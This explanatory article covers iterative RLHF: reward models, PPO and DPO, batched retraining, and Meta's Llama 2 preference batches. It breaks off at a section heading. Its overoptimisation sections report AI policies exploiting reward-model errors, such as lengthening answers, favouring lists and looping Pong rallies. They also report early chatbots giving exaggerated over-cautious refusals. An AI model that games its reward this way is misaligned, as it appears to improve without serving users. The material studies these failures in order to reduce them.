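# Iterative RLHF with batched human preference data: how successive model versions are trained and selected

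## What is RLHF, and what changes when it is repeated in batches?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. In batched iterative RLHF, developers repeat this cycle several times. Each time, people compare responses from recent versions of the language model, and their choices help fit the reward model used to train the next version.

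RLHF suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny answer, which is hard to train for because developers have no objective test of humour. Paul Christiano and colleagues used the method on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. OpenAI applied it to following instructions with InstructGPT in 2022, and trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

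As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it alongside fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is used mostly to improve style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Leading models still go through many rounds of training, but some recent recipes need fewer successive versions because they train specialist models in parallel and merge them.

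### One round, step by step

A round of RLHF needs a model that already answers questions. A freshly pretrained language model only continues text, so it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by training the model on example responses, about 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe. The resulting model is the usual starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

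Next, people compare responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how crowdworkers chatted with models that offered two responses at every turn. When the task was to get help, the worker chose the more helpful response and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred the chosen response. The researchers discarded the choices with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. Each remaining judgement was reduced to a prompt (here, the conversation so far), two responses, and one bit that marks the winner.

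The reward model learns from human comparisons to score any response. Developers usually build it by adding a small output layer to a language model, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and response. They tend to train it for one pass over the comparisons, because it overfits with more. Then they freeze it and train the policy to produce responses that it scores highly.

### The Bradley-Terry model

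The people doing the comparing supply choices and never scores, so training needs a rule that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p and puts the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as an exponential, p = eʳ, turns it into a score r that can take any value:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

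The reward model learns its scores by making the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The predicted probability of the person's choice is then σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the person had picked the other response, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The correction to the model is proportional to the probability it gave the rejected response, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already predicts well therefore change it little.

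The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, so a developer cannot compare raw scores from two separately trained reward models. By Bai and colleagues' conversion, one point of reward equals about 174 points of Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess, so our gap of 0.8 equals about 139 Elo points.

The model also assumes that responses can be ranked by giving each one a single score. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match those preferences. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) drops this assumption and uses a function that takes two responses and returns the probability that the first is preferred. Most practical systems keep the scores, since the next step needs a number to maximise.

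### What the policy maximises

The policy update has two parts, a reward and a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set 𝒟, y is a response generated by the current policy π, and 𝔼 denotes an average. The reward model is r, with frozen parameters φ. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of a model, usually the one training started from. D_KL is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. If a response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference, its log ratio is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence.

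The KL penalty coefficient, β, can be very small. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001, and divergences were typically below 100 nats, so the total penalty was usually less than 0.1 reward points. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Mathematically, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either of the two responses in the example above, which scored 1.2 and 0.4. The ideal policy then favours the higher-scoring one by about 7 to 1 at β = 0.4, and by about 3,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the policy's choice between responses depends nearly entirely on small differences in score, even when those differences are mistakes. Reward models make more of these mistakes on responses unlike the ones people compared.

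### PPO, rejection sampling fine-tuning and DPO

Developers cannot compute that ideal policy directly for a large model, because they would have to sum over every possible response. Instead, they approximate it with one of several algorithms, and the algorithm determines what they need from a new batch of comparisons.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of the early RLHF systems. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, predicts the outcome at each token (a word or part of one). The result minus the prediction is the advantage, A. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, by maximising

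$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where ρ is the token's probability now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. Once a good token has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, pushing it further gains nothing, which keeps each update small. After one to four such updates the policy writes fresh responses. PPO never trains on the human comparisons themselves. From a new batch it needs a retrained reward model, plus prompts. Bai and colleagues reused 137,000 prompts from their comparisons and added 369,000 that a language model had written.

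Rejection sampling fine-tuning omits most of this machinery. The policy generates many responses to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in the successful implementations Lambert describes), the reward model ranks them, and developers fine-tune the policy on the best one, using the same loss as in SFT. Like PPO, it needs only prompts and a retrained reward model from each batch. The name can mislead, because Anthropic's paper used "rejection sampling" to mean generating several responses, most often 16, and picking from them by reward-model score, with no fine-tuning afterwards. Lambert calls that best-of-N sampling.

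Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the ideal policy for r gives β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, yields

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

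DPO uses the reward model's loss, but computes the scores from the policy's own probabilities. It needs the labelled pairs themselves from each batch. It learns only from the responses in those pairs, which may come from older or different models, and Lambert gives this as one suggested reason why DPO does slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. Developers still use it widely because it is much simpler to run.

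### The repeated loop

The version below adapts an algorithm from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) and adds a step for choosing among candidates. Capitals mark decisions left to the developer.

```
Start with: prompts X, a starting policy π_0,
            a reward-model starting point R_init,
            older comparisons B_0 (may be empty)

 1. For round k = 1, 2, 3, ...
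 2.   Choose the policies that will respond.      WHOSE RESPONSES?
 3.   Draw a prompt x from X; sample responses y1 and y2.
 4.   Ask a person which is better; add the record to batch B_k.
 5.   Repeat steps 3-4 until the batch is done.   WHEN TO RETRAIN?
 6.   Build D_k from B_0, B_1, ..., B_k.          WHICH DATA?
 7.   Train reward model R_k, from R_init, on D_k.
 8.   Set the policy's starting weights.          START FROM WHERE?
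 9.   Train candidate policies against R_k; save checkpoints.
10.   Pick one candidate as π_k.                  WHICH ONE WINS?
```

With DPO, step 7 disappears and step 9 trains on D_k directly.

The simplest approach is to have people compare two responses from the latest policy, as Wolf and colleagues do. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which state the loop formally, use a pair of policies and take one response from each, which lets one of them explore. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers access to several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds. The researchers hoped this mixture would partly offset RLHF's tendency to make a model's responses less varied.

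Wolf and colleagues describe three options for the training data: use only the latest batch, pool every batch so far, or draw a sample of constant size from all of them. With pooling, the compute needed to train each reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues treat the choice of reward model separately, since a developer can also average the scores or the weights of models from several rounds. Anthropic pooled its data, as did Meta for Llama 2. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta kept its initial open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout.

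The new policy can start from the SFT model, from the last round's policy, or from a blend of the weights at the beginning and end of the last round. Restarting from the SFT model discards the earlier policy training. Continuing from the last round's policy keeps that training along with any flaws it introduced, and a policy whose responses have lost their variety may gain little from further training.

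Anthropic retrained roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons in that phase. Wolf and colleagues instead retrained after every 1,000 prompts, for four rounds, in a simulation where a larger reward model labelled the pairs in place of human judges.

Formal accounts often leave out how to choose which checkpoint to keep. In Wolf and colleagues' algorithm, the policy from each training run goes straight into the next round. A company that plans to release the model has many checkpoints to choose from, and the reward-model score is a poor guide because step 9 trains the policy to raise that score.

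### Three schedules, and the word "online"

Developers can spread the labelling over time in three ways.

| Schedule | When people label | Whose responses they see | What happens to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Once, before policy training | The starting policy's | It stays fixed after one training run |
| Batched iterative | In blocks, between training runs | Those of one or more recent versions | Developers retrain it every round |
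| Continuously updated | Throughout policy training | The policy's as it changes | It updates after every few labels |

One-shot RLHF, which papers often call offline, is the easiest to organise. As the table implies, its weakness is that the reward model is trained on the starting policy's responses but then has to score different responses as the policy changes.

Continuous updating is older than batched updating. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the reward model trained on comparisons as they arrived, while the agent kept learning. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* considers a sequential version that updates the policy after every pair, but uses large batches instead because updating a large language model is so expensive. The way comparisons are sold also favours batches. Lambert writes that companies selling human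 comparisons deliver them in weekly batches, and that a typical contract might run for six weeks.

Papers use "online" in several senses. Bai and colleagues called their procedure "iterated online RLHF" but warned that their usage was unconventional, because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the same one. *RLHF Workflow* uses "online iterative RLHF" for the batched loop. Elsewhere, "online" describes the algorithm. PPO is online in that sense even in one-shot RLHF, because the policy generates new responses throughout training, although a frozen reward model scores them instead of people.

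"On-policy" is nearly as ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, it strictly means data from the exact policy being trained. Lambert notes that people use it more loosely for preference data, to mean responses from the current family of models. Under the strict definition, a weekly batch is on-policy only until the first update to the new policy.

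## Why does a reward model become unreliable as the model it trains improves?

As training changes a policy, its responses become less like the ones people compared to provide the reward model's training data. The reward model can predict people's choices well on the old responses and still score the new ones wrongly, and training then reinforces those errors. The result is overoptimisation, in which the reward-model score keeps rising after the responses have stopped getting better.

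### How training finds the errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible responses to one prompt. The starting policy writes the first two 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If only the third response has this feature, at full strength, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response gets the highest score.

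This flaw hardly shows in the starting policy's responses. The reward model ranks the two common ones correctly, and only about 4% of randomly sampled pairs set the third against either of them. Policy training changes that. Applying the formula for the ideal policy from the previous section gives these results:

| | Starting policy | KL coefficient 0.1 | KL coefficient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the third response | 2% | 9% | 86% |
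| Average reward-model score | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Moderate training improves quality, mainly by moving probability from the second response to the first. Stronger training moves nearly all the probability to the third response, and quality drops below where it started. The reward-model score rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the drop.

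A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, and these errors may largely cancel out across the old responses. Policy training makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, so the errors stop cancelling out. The feature that causes a response to be overrated can be ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

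Fitting the reward model more carefully to the old comparisons does not necessarily help, because those comparisons do not determine how it should score unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, varying only the random seeds. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of just 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

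### Early evidence from games and chatbots

The problem appeared in the first deep-learning work on the method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. In one variation, they collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the reward predictor with later play.

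Those agents did poorly. On Pong, a table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The predictor had captured only part of the game's true reward. Human error cannot explain the failure, because these comparisons came from the game's own score. The experiment had only three runs per game, but Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue during training.

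Five years later, Bai and colleagues looked for the same weakness in chatbots. They first checked calibration, or whether people prefer a response as often as the score gap predicts. Reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated on comparisons similar to those in the training data. But accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. The researchers gave three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The last would lower accuracy even for a perfect reward model, since people choose each response about half the time when the true scores are close, so the drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence of the weakness.

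Their robustness experiment is more convincing. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train a policy and the other to check it. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training scored it higher. Larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these two models also shared pretraining data.

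Some of Anthropic's early policies, for example, gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to people who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task had chosen the *more* harmful response at each turn, which made conversations progressively more harmful, so the data had few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

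Bai and colleagues attributed the loss of reliability to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring responses. They proposed using the best current policy to collect more of them.

### A law for overoptimisation

Measuring the whole rise and fall with human judges would take a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

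They measured the policy's movement as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Bai and colleagues had already found that reward rises roughly in a straight line with this quantity early in training. A small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to its square. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

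$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The starting policy scores zero, and α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

$$\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$$

The gold score peaks at about 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It then declines, slowly at first, to 0.8 at 100 nats and zero at about 148 nats (d ≈ 12.2), so all the improvement is gone. Under the law, the score returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the coefficients.

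Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They associate α with the first version, in which the loss comes from noise. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent random error, choosing high scores partly means choosing errors that happen to raise the score. If quality has three times the variance of the error, three-quarters of any gain in the proxy score would be real. Under their assumptions about the noise, true quality would still keep rising, so noise alone cannot produce the decline.

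They expect the decline, and most of β, to come from responses outside the proxy's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

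Larger proxies had a smaller β, while a single value of α fitted all sizes. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 is enough to move the peak gold score to about 106 nats and raise it to 3.1. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

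The formula is an empirical fit to one family of models, and the researchers say it probably fails very close to the starting policy. A gold model also leaves out human judges' errors, which are a separate source of overoptimisation.

### What fresh labels change

In the example with three responses, only one pair in 25 from the starting policy compares the overrated response with another. If people instead compare pairs from the overoptimised policy in the last column, about one pair in four compares it with the much better first response. Their choices provide evidence of the reward model's mistake, which is used to retrain it. Sampling from the latest policy directs labels to the errors that training has just made common, without anyone having to identify them beforehand.

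Gao and colleagues extended their law to this case. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and each begins with a new reward model, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

Covering a distance d in k rounds of the loop adds βd ln k to the gold score, because each new round restarts the curve before it turns down. In the worked example, reaching d = 4.5 in two rounds raises the gold score from 1.8 to 3.0. Repeating the loop does not change the losses captured by α, such as those from noise.

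This estimate is optimistic. By the same formula, four rounds would raise the score at d = 12.2 from zero to 6.8, nearly four times the best score from a single round. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances from each round. The first assumption is doubtful, because a policy that has already improved may have less to gain. Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns at high scores, and the gains shrank over the four rounds of Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

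### How later work has revised the law

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The same formula described how win rates changed with d, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the formula's exact logarithmic form. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

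*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) revises the theory by deriving the exact gain of an ideally trained policy. The gain equals the KL penalty coefficient times the sum of the KL divergences between the old and new policies in both directions. It is proportional to d, the square root of the KL divergence, only in special cases, such as when rewards are normally distributed, so d is a convenient scale but not a universal one.

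Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that the loss from a flawed reward model depends exponentially on its errors divided by the KL coefficient, so small errors matter a lot when the KL penalty is weak. Their experiments did not test flawed reward models.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this. The new answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

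$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The intuition is simple. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and, in the idealised model, reveal nothing about any others. Even the best of n random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 41%. Each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more nats of movement, and a policy that moves further risks overoptimisation.

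They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, and clearly better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though plain log M did nearly as well in several tests. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and did not train a new one.

The proof's most important assumption for iterative RLHF is that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about which responses are good. This holds in one-shot RLHF, but iterative RLHF violates it by design, because later rounds sample from a policy that earlier labels have improved. The logarithmic limit therefore describes the slow returns from adding labels to one large initial batch. It does not show how much the same labels could achieve if developers spread them over several rounds, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

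### Remedies that need no new labels

A stronger KL penalty is the easiest option, but it discourages good changes along with bad ones. Researchers disagree on whether it does more than limit how far the model moves from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence, though it may take more training steps.

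A KL limit that is safe for one model may also be wrong for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty for moving away from its starting policy overoptimised severely, while models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar divergences without immediately collapsing.

Early stopping gives up any gain beyond the peak, which caps the gold score at 1.8 in the worked example. Developers also have to find the peak, and they can't identify it from the reward-model score. Asking people to compare checkpoints is reliable but, as Bai and colleagues note, slow and expensive, and it still requires new labels. A second reward model is cheaper but may make the same mistakes as the first.

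Developers try to detect unreliable scores by training an ensemble of reward models. When the models disagree about a response, developers lower its score, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for the spread. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a simulation where a quarter of the labels were wrong. Five reward models with a KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was significantly worse.

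Results with human comparisons were less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped but did not solve the problem. About 8% of the responses in their helpfulness data were lists, but after training against a five-model ensemble, roughly 50% of the trained model's responses were lists. The ensemble members all gave lists high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues predicts this, because averaging more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves the shared ones. The most effective ensembles also needed the most computation, since each member required its own pretraining run. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that even lighter versions take extra memory and computation.

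More recent methods update the reward model using the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model partway through policy training, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. Policies trained this way kept improving after standard PPO had stalled. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses throughout PPO, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses the policy's internal states for a similar purpose.

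Reweighting could fix the three-response example, because 4% of the original pairs already expose the mistake. It would not help with an overrated response that the starting policy writes once in a million attempts. A batch of 100,000 comparisons would probably not include that response, so there would be no label to reweight.

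## How did Llama 2 turn weekly batches of comparisons into five versions?

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gave the most detailed early public account of how a large company ran the RLHF loop. The models' main rival was the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Meta has long since replaced them, but the paper is still useful because companies rarely publish this kind of detail. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

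Thomas Scialom, who led Meta's Llama 2 project, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that his team did not know whether it needed 100,000 annotations or 10 million, or how often to retrain. Meta had little to copy because the developers of comparable systems had not published those details.

### Fourteen weekly batches

Scialom had an annotation budget in the millions of dollars and at first planned to spend much of it on example responses for SFT. After a few weeks, he found that the model's answers were usually better than the ones annotators wrote. Touvron and colleagues describe a similar check on 180 examples, in which the SFT model's responses were often competitive with the human ones. They stopped collecting examples at 27,540 and moved the effort to comparisons, because people can judge responses they could not have written.

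Each annotator wrote a prompt, saw two responses and chose one. The responses came from two model variants, with varying sampling temperatures, to make them less alike. The annotator also marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. To qualify, candidates had to pass four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions.

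Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate instructions. For the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to draw out an unsafe response, then picked the safer of two responses. They also recorded whether each response was safe. In 47% of the safety comparisons both responses were safe, in 35% both were unsafe, and in 18% only the chosen response was safe. The researchers left out any comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

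Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches:

| Batch | Comparisons | Tokens per response | Batch | Comparisons | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 | 8 | 95,235 | 212 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 171 | 9 | 127,235 | 215 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 196 | 10 | 136,729 | 230 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 183 | 11 | 136,868 | 251 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 163 | 12 | 181,293 | 251 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 198 | 13 | 210,881 | 256 |
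| 7 | 84,388 | 210 | 14 | 249,356 | 259 |

The first two batches contained slightly more comparisons than Anthropic had gathered in its whole weekly phase. Batches grew because Meta kept adding annotators and the existing ones became faster. The first seven weeks therefore supplied only 20% of the comparisons and the last four supplied 55%, so most of the comparisons are between responses from fairly late models.

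*Llama 2 follow-up* (2023), a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, put the cost of the comparisons at about $8 million, or roughly $5.60 each. This is an outside estimate based on market rates.

Examples also got longer, from an average of 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Individual responses grew by more than 60% over the same period, while the average number of turns barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.3. The deliberate shift towards longer conversations that Touvron and colleagues cite can therefore only be part of the reason. Harder prompts may have needed longer answers, or the reward models may have favoured length, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

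### Why near-ties became more common

As the weeks passed, annotators chose "negligibly better/unsure" much more often and "significantly better" less often. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to each batch's responses coming from better models than the last, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

Training also made the answers more uniform. Reward-model scores for successive versions showed that the worst responses gradually disappeared. This left fewer easy comparisons, since a comparison is easy when one of the answers is terrible. On factual questions, later versions tended to give the same answer every time, even at high sampling temperatures, but they kept more variety on creative prompts.

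Near-ties make labels less useful for ranking responses. If 90% of people would prefer response A, a single label is right nine times out of ten. If only 55% would, a single label is little better than a coin toss, and establishing the winner with 95% confidence would take nearly 400 labels on that pair. A reward model needs fewer labels per pair because it pools evidence from similar pairs, but it still needs more to learn small differences than large ones.

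However, the trend is an imperfect measure of improvement. Meta used one category both for responses of nearly equal quality and for responses the annotator could not tell apart. Prompts also became harder by design, as annotators moved from simple requests to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. Some of the later uncertainty may therefore come from annotators struggling to judge difficult answers.

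### Two reward models

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals can conflict. For example, detailed bomb-making instructions are helpful to someone who asks for them, but unsafe. A single reward model would have to recognise dangerous prompts as well as judge the answers.

Both reward models started from a checkpoint of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model missing some of that knowledge might, for instance, score invented facts too highly.

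The basic loss was the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section. Since annotators had also recorded how strongly they preferred the winner, Meta added a margin m:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

Llama 2 tested two versions of the margin m. The smaller version set m to 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for near-ties. The larger version used 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the preferred response scores 0.8 higher than the other, the loss without a margin is 0.37. If the annotator rated it significantly better, the loss rises to 0.80 with the small margin and 2.31 with the large one, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

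The margin improved accuracy only slightly. For helpfulness, accuracy on the clearest pairs rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small one and 80.7% with the large one. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties. Margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, which could matter for PPO, an algorithm sensitive to how rewards are distributed. With a margin, the gap between two scores also no longer converts directly into the probability that a person would prefer one response.

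A second addition helped the safety model more. Meta trained it both to rank responses and to classify them as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe responses it caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

Before the first batches arrived, Meta trained its reward models on open datasets of comparisons. It kept these data in the mixture because they did no visible harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit. Meta trained the final helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample of its safety comparisons and the open data. It trained the safety model on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up 10% of the mixture. That 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

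From every batch, the researchers set aside 1,000 comparisons for testing. The final reward models predicted the annotators' choices with these accuracies:

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness set | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness model, safety set | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
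| Safety model, safety set | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Safety model, helpfulness set | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

Overall accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, and many of the errors were on near-ties, where people also agree with one another less. GPT-4, which Meta asked to choose the better answer without special training, scored 58.6% on the helpfulness set and 58.1% on the safety set. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy.

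The growth in near-ties makes overall accuracy hard to compare over time, because an unchanged reward model could score lower from batch to batch. The helpfulness model would score 66% on a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of pair. It would score 62% if 10% of pairs were "significantly better", 20% "better", 30% "slightly better" and 40% near-ties.

Touvron and colleagues also trained reward models of several sizes on the data collected up to each week. Accuracy rose with more data and with larger models, and it was still rising when collection ended. When asked a year later how many labels were enough, Scialom said he still did not know, only that the gains had not yet levelled off.

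That curve does not show how much of the gain came from keeping the comparisons up to date, because each week added more labels and also included responses from newer models. Touvron and colleagues collected fresh comparisons before each new round of training because, they write, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it is not trained on the latest policy's responses. They cite earlier work for this claim and do not report a test of their own, such as training one reward model on old comparisons and another on the same number of new ones.

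### Four versions by rejection sampling

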